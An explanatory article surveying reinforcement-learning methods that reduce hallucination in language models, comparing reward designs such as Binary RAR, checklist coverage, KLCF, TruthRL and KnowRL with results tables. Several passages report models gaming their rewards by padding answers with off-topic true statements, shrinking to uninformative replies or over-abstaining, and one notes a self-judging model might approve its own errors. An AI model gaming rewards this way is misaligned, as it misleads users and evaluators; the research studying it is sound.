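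The team first tried to pick fact-seeking questions out of real chatbot conversations, but the results were noisy, so they had Llama 4 write 7,000 questions modelled on real user prompts and on LongFact. They used 3,000 to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B on its own most precise answers, and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning, with four answers to each prompt. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. A GPT-4o judge compared each trained model's answers with the original model's.

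| Llama 3.1 8B | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on precision pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail ($\lambda=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three ($\lambda=0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
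| GRPO: all three ($\lambda=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The main model was trained with a reward for precision and relevance, without the detail term. Compared with the untrained model, its precision is 23.1 points higher, it makes 23% more supported claims, and its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer.

Rewarding precision alone gained slightly more, 24.7 points, but the judge preferred this model's answers only 43.5% of the time. The model gave more supported claims than before, although a precision reward can encourage shorter answers. The "+1" in the formula may have helped. Its stated purpose is to avoid division by zero, but it also gives fully correct answers a higher score when they contain more claims. An answer with one correct claim out of one scores only 0.50, while an answer with 20 out of 20 scores 0.95.

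The model had instead learned to make accurate claims that did not answer the question. The answer about Leon Wildes that turned into a lecture on immigration law comes from this project's early experiments. Suppose an attempt to answer the question gives three supported claims out of six, and the lecture gives 30 out of 31. The precision term is 0.43 for the attempt and 0.94 for the lecture, so GRPO will make the lecture more probable. Adding the detail term made this worse. Precision and the number of supported claims both rose, but the win rate dropped to 36.9% because the model was padding its answers with general truths.

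The relevance term pushed the win rate back above 50%. At 0.1 it was too small to reverse a gap as large as the one in this example, so it presumably matters mostly when answers have similar precision. A strong detail term can outweigh it. With $\lambda=0.1$, an off-topic answer with 60 supported claims gains 0.107 over a relevant one with 20, more than the 0.1 it loses for being off-topic. The win rate in that experiment fell back to 45.7%.

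The table also allows a fairer test of online training than the comparison the paper emphasises, between DPO's 37.8% win rate and GRPO's 54.4%. The DPO pairs ranked answers by precision alone, so the matching GRPO run is the one that rewarded only precision. That run beat DPO by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 supported claims and 5.7 points of win rate. Online training helped, but most of the 16.6-point gap in win rate came from the relevance term, which a developer could also use to build preference pairs.

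Results varied across datasets. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, so more than half the claims still lacked support. On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, but the win rate was 47.1%. The researchers did not have people check any answers. Training and evaluation used different underlying models, but both used VeriScore's method, so some of the gain could come from writing in a way that VeriScore tends to accept.

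### An all-or-nothing reward

*Binary RAR* (binary retrieval-augmented reward), from Chen, Asai and colleagues, uses the contradiction check from the section on scoring as its reward. An answer gets a reward of 1 if the verifier finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

This reward gives a model no reason to add information, because even a claim that is certain to be true doesn't increase it, and a claim that might be wrong lowers the chance of passing. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of contradicting the evidence, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 30 claims passes 21% of the time. The KL penalty therefore has to keep answers informative.

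The optimum of the penalised objective, which scales each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, suggests why an all-or-nothing reward might do less damage to a model's writing than a graded one. Under an all-or-nothing reward, all passing answers score the same, so they keep the proportions they had in the original model. If the original was three times as likely to write a detailed correct biography as a vague correct one, the optimal model is too. A graded reward changes those proportions. With $\beta=0.001$, an answer that scores 0.95 gains on one that scores 0.90 by a factor of $e^{50}$, even if the verifier scored it higher only because of its style. Real training stops far short of this optimum.

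The team trained two Qwen3 reasoning models on real user prompts, with eight answers to each prompt. They compared Binary RAR with SFT, DPO and two other rewards for GRPO: VeriScore's precision and a language model's rating of general quality. The long-answer tests are biographies and WildHalu. The short-answer tests are PopQA and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In both short-answer tests, the model is instructed to abstain when unsure. In AlpacaEval, a judge compares the model's answers to general instructions with those of a fixed opponent, with a correction for length.

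| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination rate, long answers | Hallucination rate, short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

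Training for general quality made long answers less accurate. When the researchers corrected the factual error in one answer, the quality judge's rating rose by only 0.1.

Both factuality rewards cut errors far more than DPO did, even when DPO and GRPO both used VeriScore. But the online VeriScore run lost 12.5 points on AlpacaEval, while DPO lost 1.7. The model had learned to write general, trivially true descriptions, much as in the Meta experiments. Online training seems to push a model further towards whatever the reward favours, including answers that exploit the reward's flaws.

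On long answers, Binary RAR's advantage over VeriScore was mostly on biographies, where the hallucination rates were 45.8% and 51.7%. On WildHalu the rates were nearly equal, at 29.2% and 29.5%. The gap was wider for the smaller Qwen3-4B, which had average hallucination rates of 37.7% with Binary RAR and 46.9% with VeriScore.

The claim counts on biographies are the best evidence that the method removes errors selectively. Qwen3-8B went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5.

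On short questions, the improvement came from abstaining, since "I don't know" contradicts no document and so earns the full reward. The trained model abstained on 55.2% of PopQA questions and 27.5% of GPQA questions. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% on PopQA and from 50.0% to 28.3% on GPQA. Correct answers also fell, from about 20% to 18% on PopQA and from about 49% to 44% on GPQA. This drop didn't come from lost knowledge, because when the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it was slightly more accurate than before training on both tests.

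The ten ability tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding. The 8B model's average rose by 0.6 points and the 4B model's fell by 0.5, so the training did little harm on these tests. This is partly because the team used the same tests to decide when to stop training, and stopped if a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of them.

### What happens without a strong KL penalty

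With $\beta$ set to 0.001, the model exploited the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and it scored lower on AlpacaEval. Raising $\beta$ to 0.003 prevented this. In theory, any positive $\beta$ would preserve the proportions among passing answers, so the failure must come from how training proceeds in practice. Short answers pass more often, so they receive most of the early reward, and the model may then learn to be brief everywhere.

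The paper doesn't name the model in this experiment. It was probably the 4B model, because the main 8B run used 0.001 without collapsing. If so, the safe value depends on the model, and a developer has to find it by trial and error.

The researchers also tested three rewards that lie between VeriScore and Binary RAR. One gave a reward of 1 when VeriScore's precision exceeded 0.5. Another was the share of claims that no document contradicted. For the third, the Binary RAR verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10. The model learned to exploit a weakness in each reward, and all three led to lower AlpacaEval scores. Under the share-of-claims reward, for example, it made accurate statements that were less relevant to the question. An all-or-nothing score and a contradiction check were each insufficient alone.

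### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

A reward can't account for missing facts unless something specifies which facts the answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each question its own checklist. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each draft a list of key points, and a third model merges the drafts into a list of up to 25 points, some required and some optional. A good checklist for a biography of Mary I would require an explanation of how she became queen, whereas a reward that only counts supported claims would not.

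Let $r_c$ of the $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of the $o_t$ optional points appear in the answer. The coverage score is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t}, & r_c<r_t,\\[2mm] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t}, & r_c=r_t,\end{cases}$$

or 0.8 if the answer covers every required point and the list has no optional ones. An answer with six of eight required points scores 0.6 however many optional points it adds. One with all eight and half the optional points scores 0.9.

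The support score $G$ is binary, as in Binary RAR, but its criterion is stricter. $G$ is 1 only if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence in the answer. The researchers trained two small reasoning models with GRPO on 4,000 prompts, half of which came with a document to answer from. For Qwen3-4B, the table shows averages over four tests of long answers, followed by results on two unrelated tests. CL-bench tests whether a model can learn from material in its prompt, and the creative-writing score is a win rate against a fixed opponent.

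| Reward | Fully supported answers | Coverage | Claims per answer | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 12.6% | 20.8% |
| Support: $G$ | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 9.0% | 10.8% |
| Support, detail, relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 | 13.1% | 20.6% |
| Checklist: $C$ | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 15.9% | 37.6% |
| $0.5G+0.5C$ | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 | 13.5% | 18.0% |
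| $0.5G+0.4C+0.1R_{\text{rel}}$ | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 13.6% | 29.2% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers but lowered coverage by more than a quarter. Rewarding the checklist alone raised coverage but lowered the share of fully supported answers, as the model covered more points by more than doubling its number of claims. The third reward resembles the Meta formula, with $G$ in place of precision. It raised the number of claims without raising coverage, which suggests that the extra facts were not the important ones.

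The last row is the mixture that Wang and colleagues recommend, where $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. A complete answer that has one unsupported sentence but wins this comparison earns 0 under the support reward and 0.50 under the mixture. A fully supported one-sentence answer that covers one of eight required points and loses the comparison earns 1 under the support reward and 0.54 under the mixture. The mixture therefore largely removes the incentive to say almost nothing. An answer that is complete, fully supported and preferred earns 1 under the mixture.

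The mixture was the only reward that improved both models on support and on both unrelated tests. The other model was an 8B Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Its share of fully supported answers rose from 20.6% to 38.2% with the mixture and to 51.2% with support alone, but support alone cut its CL-bench score from 6.4% to 1.7%. In early runs with the support reward, this model's answers shrank within a few steps, so the team added a fixed penalty for very short answers.

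The gains on unrelated tests call for some caution. Qwen's score on CL-bench rose by a single point. The creative-writing score rose more, but the models that did best there also wrote the most claims elsewhere, and the paper mentions no correction for length.

The average overstates how much coverage Qwen lost under the support reward. About 70% of the drop comes from one of the four tests, biographies written without any source to consult. Coverage there fell from about 0.39 to nearly zero whichever reward was used in training, even the one for coverage alone, so the support reward can't be the specific cause. On LongFact, which also relies on what the model can recall, Qwen's coverage held steady at about 0.26 under the support reward, while its share of fully supported answers rose from 17% to 33%. Most of the remaining loss was on questions with a document to answer from. The other model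 lost coverage on all four tests, so the problem is still real.

### Why the two studies disagree about usefulness

Binary RAR and the support reward both give either full reward or none, and both teams trained Qwen3-4B. However, Binary RAR raised the model's AlpacaEval score from 41.7 to 43.0, while the support reward halved the model's win rate in creative writing.

Part of the explanation is probably how the two rewards treat unverified claims. A true but obscure fact passes the contradiction check but fails the support check, so the support reward discourages more of what a model knows. Training also differed. Binary RAR relies on a KL penalty, and the team stopped early when abilities declined. *From Refuse to Richness* mentions no such penalty or stopping rule, and its learning rate was three times as high. Binary RAR failed in a similar way when its penalty was weak, so the difference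 in training is a strong candidate explanation.

An earlier experiment by the same group as the checklist work adds another reason. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, also trained Qwen3-4B with an all-or-nothing support score, and they removed the KL penalty. They reported the number of claims per answer and the share that had support. Multiplying the two gives the number of supported claims:

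| Qwen3-4B | Claims per answer | Share supported | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

On biographies, where most of the original claims were false, the model could cut half its claims and still state more true ones. On the other two tests, most claims were already true, so writing less meant omitting true claims. Binary RAR's steady count of correct claims was measured on biographies, where about 70% of the model's claims were wrong before training. The count may not hold steady for subjects the model knows well.

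The two teams also mean different things by usefulness. A judge can like a short answer that omits an important point, particularly if the judge doesn't know the point is missing. Neither Binary RAR's tests nor a count of correct claims would show that an important point was left out. The creative-writing test measures something that neither reward was meant to improve. No experiment has changed the error definition, the KL penalty and the subject matter one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

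The 2025 experiments also show that brevity is hard to correct afterwards. The model wrote less even though the reward already included a small penalty for uninformative answers. Wang and colleagues then tried a bonus for answers that a judge rated more informative than the original model's. The number of claims hardly rose, perhaps because the judge rated short, accurate answers above long ones full of errors. A bonus based on the number of claims lengthened the answers but gave the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared.

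They also compared their all-or-nothing score with a graded one, the share of supported claims. The graded score did slightly better on the accuracy of individual claims. This conflicts with the view that an all-or-nothing reward is better in itself, and suggests that much of Binary RAR's success comes from the contradiction check and the KL penalty.

### A checklist of facts the model already knows

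A checklist written by GPT-5.4 and Gemini can require facts that a 4-billion-parameter model never learned. Rewarding the model for covering those facts encourages it to guess, which careful selection of fine-tuning data tries to avoid. This may be one reason the checklist reward alone cut Qwen's share of fully supported answers by more than half.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Their method, KLCF, works as follows:

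1. The base model answers each training question eight times.
2. A program extracts the claims from all eight answers and checks them against Wikipedia.
3. The supported claims, without duplicates and trivia, become the checklist for that question.
4. The supported and refuted claims together train a small *truthfulness model*, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

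Reinforcement learning then needs no searches. The main part of the reward is

$$R=\kappa\,\frac{N_{+}}{N_{+}+N_{-}+N_{0}}+\gamma\,\frac{N_{+}}{N_{+}+N_{-}}+\mu\,\bar{s},$$

where $N_+$, $N_-$ and $N_0$ count the checklist facts that the answer states correctly, contradicts and omits. The last term, $\bar{s}$, is the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, including those outside the checklist. Smaller terms cover format, length and general quality.

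For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model, the weights had a large effect. Precision and recall in this table come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and the win rate is on LongFact against the untrained model:

| Reward | FActScore | Precision | Recall at 32 | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.8% | 43.5% | 0.661 | – |
| Checklist terms only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 0.678 | 95.0% |
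| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 61.2% | 55.2% | 0.681 | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 0.369 | 36.8% |

Training on the truthfulness score alone produced accurate but sparse answers that the judge rated poorly. Weighting the truthfulness score and the checklist terms equally raised precision by 12 points without lowering recall. The checklist terms alone hardly changed precision, whereas Wang and colleagues' checklist led to many more unsupported answers. This is consistent with the idea that a checklist of known facts is safer, though the KLCF terms also penalise contradictions and the studies differ in many other ways.

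The win rates of about 95% are less impressive than they look, because the opponent is a base model with ten examples in its prompt and no training as an assistant. Accuracy also improved less for Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant. It went from 61.1% to 65.0% on FActScore and from 78.8% to 80.8% precision on LongFact. Its recall at 64 on LongFact rose from 0.412 to 0.686, so KLCF mostly led this model to include more of its existing knowledge in its answers.

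Li and colleagues also compared online and offline training directly. Starting from a version of the 14B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, they used FActScore either to rank pairs for offline DPO or as the reward for online GRPO. GRPO reached 64.7% precision on LongWiki, compared with 53.8% for DPO, but its win rate on LongFact was 29.6%, compared with 47.2% for DPO. As with VeriScore, online training improved what the reward measured more than offline training did, but it also did more harm to qualities the reward left out.

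KLCF's weak point is its truthfulness model, which scores claims without checking evidence during training. A plausible falsehood can therefore earn a high score, much as a verifier without documents accepted the false claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian. Checking the claims used to train the truthfulness model against Wikipedia reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. By design, the method also can't teach the language model new facts.

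### Rewards for single statements and reasoning steps

Mask-DPO treats true and false sentences differently by leaving some of them out of the loss. Online methods can instead give each statement its own reward.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, call their version RLFH. The model in training also serves as the judge. It splits its own answer into statements, compares each with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and labels it correct, wrong or too vague to verify, with separate labels for statements that express doubt. It also rates from 1 to 5 how informative the statement is. The reward for truth is

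$$r_{\text{truth}}=\alpha\,f(k_{\text{truth}})\,\big|g(k_{\text{info}})\big|,$$

where $f$ turns the label into a positive or negative number and $g$ turns the rating into a weight, so an error about something important costs more than a trivial one. The program places this reward on the last token of the statement. Each sentence earns a further reward for being informative, which keeps the model from refusing everything. PPO then does the training.

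The experiment's most useful result is a comparison of the same feedback at three levels of detail. The scores are average factual precision over two sets of questions and one set of biographies:

| Reward attached to | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| The whole answer | 0.647 | 0.651 |
| Each sentence | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| Each statement | 0.686 | 0.668 |

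Finer rewards worked better for both models, although the total gains were only three to five points. Qwen also answered fewer of the biography prompts after training (59%, down from 73%), and the biographies it wrote had fewer correct facts as well as fewer errors.

Letting the model grade itself worked at least as well here as using a fixed judge. For Llama, the average score was 0.686 when the current model judged and 0.675 when a frozen copy of the original did. The retrieved passages probably help, since the model has to compare each statement with a text instead of deciding from memory. Wen and colleagues still warn that a model could come to approve its own errors, and that people might find this hard to detect.

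Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, apply a similar idea to the reasoning that comes before an answer. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. Their method, FSPO, gives each sentence of reasoning +1 if the supplied evidence implies it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

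FSPO takes the advantage GRPO computes for each answer and adjusts it sentence by sentence. If an answer scores above its group's average but one sentence contradicts the evidence, FSPO flips the sign of the advantage for that sentence's tokens, which makes them less probable. If an answer scores below the average, its verified sentences still become more probable.

Training with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, in which the model must say which of two answers is right, and from 65.2% to 89.5% on school mathematics. Reinforcement learning on mathematics therefore need not make a model less truthful if the reward also covers facts. None of these tests requires a long answer, so the results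 don't show whether FSPO would improve a biography.

Some evidence suggests that checking the reasoning can hurt performance on long answers. When Wang and colleagues verified every claim in both the reasoning and the answer, their model improved on questions about a document but got worse on LongFact. They suspect that the judge treated tentative ideas as final claims, although the model later corrected them. FSPO partly avoids this because exploratory remarks such as "Wait" score 0, but it still penalises a wrong first guess that contradicts the evidence. Wang and colleagues ultimately had the model summarise its reasoning and checked only the summary, which gave more even results across their tests.

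## Rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the same full reward as a correct answer, but most methods that train abstention directly reward it less than a correct answer and more than a wrong one. Where the reward falls between those two determines how likely an answer must be to be correct for answering to have a higher expected reward than abstaining.

### When answering pays

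Let a model's answer be right with probability $p$, and let $r_c$, $r_a$ and $r_w$ be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p\,r_c+(1-p)\,r_w>r_a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}.$$

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being correct, $p$, is above 1/2. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses +2, +1 and −1. This raises the threshold to 2/3, because a wrong answer scores two points less than abstaining, while a correct one scores only one point more. Wang and colleagues gave abstentions on short questions a reward of only 0.1 in their 2025 experiments with Qwen3-4B.

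| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | +1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | +2 | +1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Binary RAR is the opposite extreme from the accuracy-only scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise in benchmarks. Even an answer that is certain to be right earns no more than abstaining. The reward therefore never favours answering, and only the KL penalty keeps the model from abstaining on everything.

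A developer who knows how harmful errors are can decide how confident a model should be before it answers, then set the penalty for wrong answers to match. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$, the model maximizes its expected reward by answering only when its probability of being right is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For a threshold of 90%, the developer sets $\lambda$ to 9.

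### How GRPO applies the threshold

Suppose a GRPO group of four responses contains one abstention and three wrong answers. Under TruthRL's reward, they score 0, −1, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The abstention gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to abstain on this question. If the reward only distinguished correct answers from everything else, all four would score the same and every advantage would be zero.

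Now suppose the group has two correct answers, one abstention and one wrong answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.83. The correct answers get about +0.90 each, the abstention −0.30 and the wrong answer −1.51. Training now discourages abstaining, but much less than it discourages the error. A reward based only on correctness would give the abstention and the error the same advantage, −1.

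An abstention gains whenever wrong answers outnumber correct ones in its group, which is the 50% threshold again. Wei and colleagues describe any group with an abstention and at least one correct answer as one that penalises abstaining, but that isn't quite right. In a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of +0.30.

Because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers would train a model exactly as +1, 0 and −1 do. Only the relative position of the abstention reward between the other two matters.

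### The hallucination tax

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers on how often models decline to answer. They trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems, then tested them on unanswerable problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined at most 1% of the unanswerable mathematics problems after training.

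In one such problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the task is to find the missing number from the average of the rest. In the original version, the numbers start at 1. Without that condition the problem has no unique answer, but a model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

To repair the damage, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by deleting a condition, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. Declining earned 1 on these problems and 0 on solvable ones. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after standard training and after training with the 10% mixture:

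| Model | Word problems | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by five points or less, although the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems. Accuracy fell further when a larger share of the training problems was unanswerable. With a 50% share, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy dropped from about 55% to 45%, and Llama's from 36% to 25%. The 10% mixture had little effect on the smallest model, which needed 30%. Mistakes in the training data may explain some of the lost accuracy. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that about 13% of o3-mini's edits had failed to produce a proper unanswerable problem.

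The factual test contained only questions that nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100%. The results are therefore limited evidence for the researchers' interpretation that the models learned to recognise their own ignorance. The models also got no reward for declining a solvable problem that was too hard for them, so guessing remained the better choice on those problems.

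### R-Tuning

In an earlier approach, *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used supervised fine-tuning. They had a model answer each training question once and sorted the questions by whether its answer was correct. They then trained the model on the correct answer to every question, followed by "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then "I am sure" if the model had originally answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it had not.

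After training, the model answers first and then rates its certainty. Its confidence score combines the probabilities of its answer and of the word "sure". To test this score, Zhang and colleagues ranked answers by confidence and calculated *average precision*, which is high when the correct answers come near the top. On MMLU subjects covered in training, Llama 13B scored 68.9, compared with 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On subjects left out of training, the scores were 77.4 and 67.4. But on unfamiliar kinds of question from another dataset, ParaRel, the 7B model scored 74.6, below the 78.1 from ordinary fine-tuning.

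This version still trains the model to state facts it doesn't know and then add that it is unsure. The researchers also tried replacing those answers with an expression of uncertainty, which is closer to what later papers call R-Tuning. They also found that they could sort the questions without an answer key. When they sampled ten answers per question and labelled the half of the questions with the most disagreement "unsure", average precision was generally even higher.

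### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions that comes with web pages, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. In every prompt, they instructed the model to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. They used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to compare the answers with reference answers, for the reward and in the tests.

They compared TruthRL with several alternatives. *SFT* imitates the reference answers. Their *R-Tuning* samples 256 answers to each training question and, if all are wrong, makes "I don't know" the target. *RFT* does something similar with the model's own reasoning, choosing chains that end in a correct answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know". *RLKF* is an earlier reinforcement learning method for declining unknown questions. The last comparison uses GRPO with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything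 else. The table gives averages over the four question sets for Llama 3.1 8B, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt:

| Llama 3.1 8B | No retrieval: correct / wrong | Retrieval: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.1% / 53.1% | 37.7% / 54.1% |
| SFT | 24.8% / 75.2% | 41.1% / 58.9% |
| RFT | 31.7% / 56.8% | 37.7% / 53.5% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% / 33.5% | 40.1% / 48.8% |
| RLKF | 24.9% / 34.7% | 37.0% / 35.4% |
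| GRPO, correct or not | 36.7% / 63.3% | 52.2% / 47.7% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% / 20.5% | 44.4% / 18.8% |

On CRAG with retrieval, the setting closest to the training data, wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% while correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model learned to use the retrieved documents better and to abstain when they didn't help. Without retrieval, the model has little new information to draw on, and average accuracy fell from 32.1% to 31.0%. Nearly all the improvement in that setting came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions, and the trained model abstained in almost half of its responses.

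Qwen2.5-7B lost more accuracy for the same benefit. Without retrieval, its wrong answers fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, but its correct answers also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%. With retrieval, it lost only one percentage point of accuracy. The method also worked on larger models, though they had less room to improve. With retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B's wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, and its accuracy didn't change.

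Online training made a large difference. DPO, with "I don't know" as the preferred answer to unknown questions, left 51.1% of answers wrong in the retrieval setting. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs reduced this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. Telling the model during training which questions were beyond its knowledge did not improve TruthRL. The researchers suspect that this information went out of date as the model learned, because they had collected it only once, before training.

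They also varied the reward for abstaining, and the model's behaviour on CRAG with retrieval moved as the threshold formula predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. However, their main measure, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, gives wrong answers the same weight as the zero-reward scheme does. If a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 performs better. The reward should therefore depend on how harmful wrong answers are, and should differ between a medical service and a quiz app.

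### KnowRL

KnowRL also checks the reasoning that precedes the answer. GPT-4o-mini splits the reasoning into atomic facts and checks them against a knowledge base. The share of facts with support, between 0 and 1, is added to the reward of +2 for a correct answer, +1 for a refusal or −1 for a wrong answer. A correctly formatted response gets another point. The fact score can shift the probability of being correct above which answering has a higher expected reward than refusing. If 60% of the facts behind an answer have support and a refusal states no facts, this threshold falls from 67% to 47%.

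Ren and colleagues trained two reasoning models with 7 billion parameters and tested them on 300 questions each from SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. For one of the models, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 78.0% to 57.7%. Refusals rose by the same amount, and the model got five questions right both before and after training.

A second evaluation averaged five sampled answers per question, which makes it more reliable. This table adds the share of correct answers, calculated from the reported rates:

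| Model and test | Correct | Wrong | Correct among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, SimpleQA | 4.8% → 3.2% | 59.5% → 40.2% | 7.5% → 7.3% |
| Skywork, Chinese SimpleQA | 7.1% → 3.3% | 57.9% → 28.4% | 11.0% → 10.3% |
| DeepSeek, SimpleQA | 3.2% → 2.8% | 62.5% → 48.3% | 4.9% → 5.5% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese SimpleQA | 6.8% → 2.6% | 60.3% → 28.1% | 10.2% → 8.4% |

If a model abstains mainly on questions it can't answer, the share of correct answers among the rest should rise, but here it fell in three of four cases. On the Chinese questions, Skywork gave 54% fewer correct answers and 51% fewer wrong ones, about what random refusal would produce. The researchers describe the change as learning to recognise the limits of the model's knowledge, but the models mostly seem to refuse more often. That may still be an improvement for models that know so few of the answers.

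The fact-checking also seems to contribute little to the reduction in errors. Trained with only the format and fact terms, the DeepSeek model answered 80.7% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, more than before training. Trained with only the format and correctness terms, it answered 60.7% wrongly, close to the full method's 57.7%. On the Chinese questions, the error rate was 41.0% without the fact term and 58.3% with the full method.

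Changing the reward for refusing from +1 to −1 removes any incentive to refuse, and wrong answers went back up to 78.7%. Refusals rose early in this run and then fell. The model probably refused more at first because its errors scored badly, then shifted to guessing because guesses scored no worse than refusals.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A threshold set in training is the same for everyone who uses the model. If the model instead gives an answer with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, each user can decide which answers to trust. Wei and colleagues list the reward formulas of three methods that train this. In the table, $I$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the last column gives the expected reward of a model that states its true chance of being right:

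| Method | Reward | Expected reward when $c=p$ |
|---|---|---|
| RLCR (2026) | $I-(c-I)^2$ | $p^2$ |
| SaySelf (2024) | $1-2(I-c)^2$ | $1-2p(1-p)$ |
| Rewarding Doubt (2026) | $I\log c+(1-I)\log(1-c)$ | $p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ |

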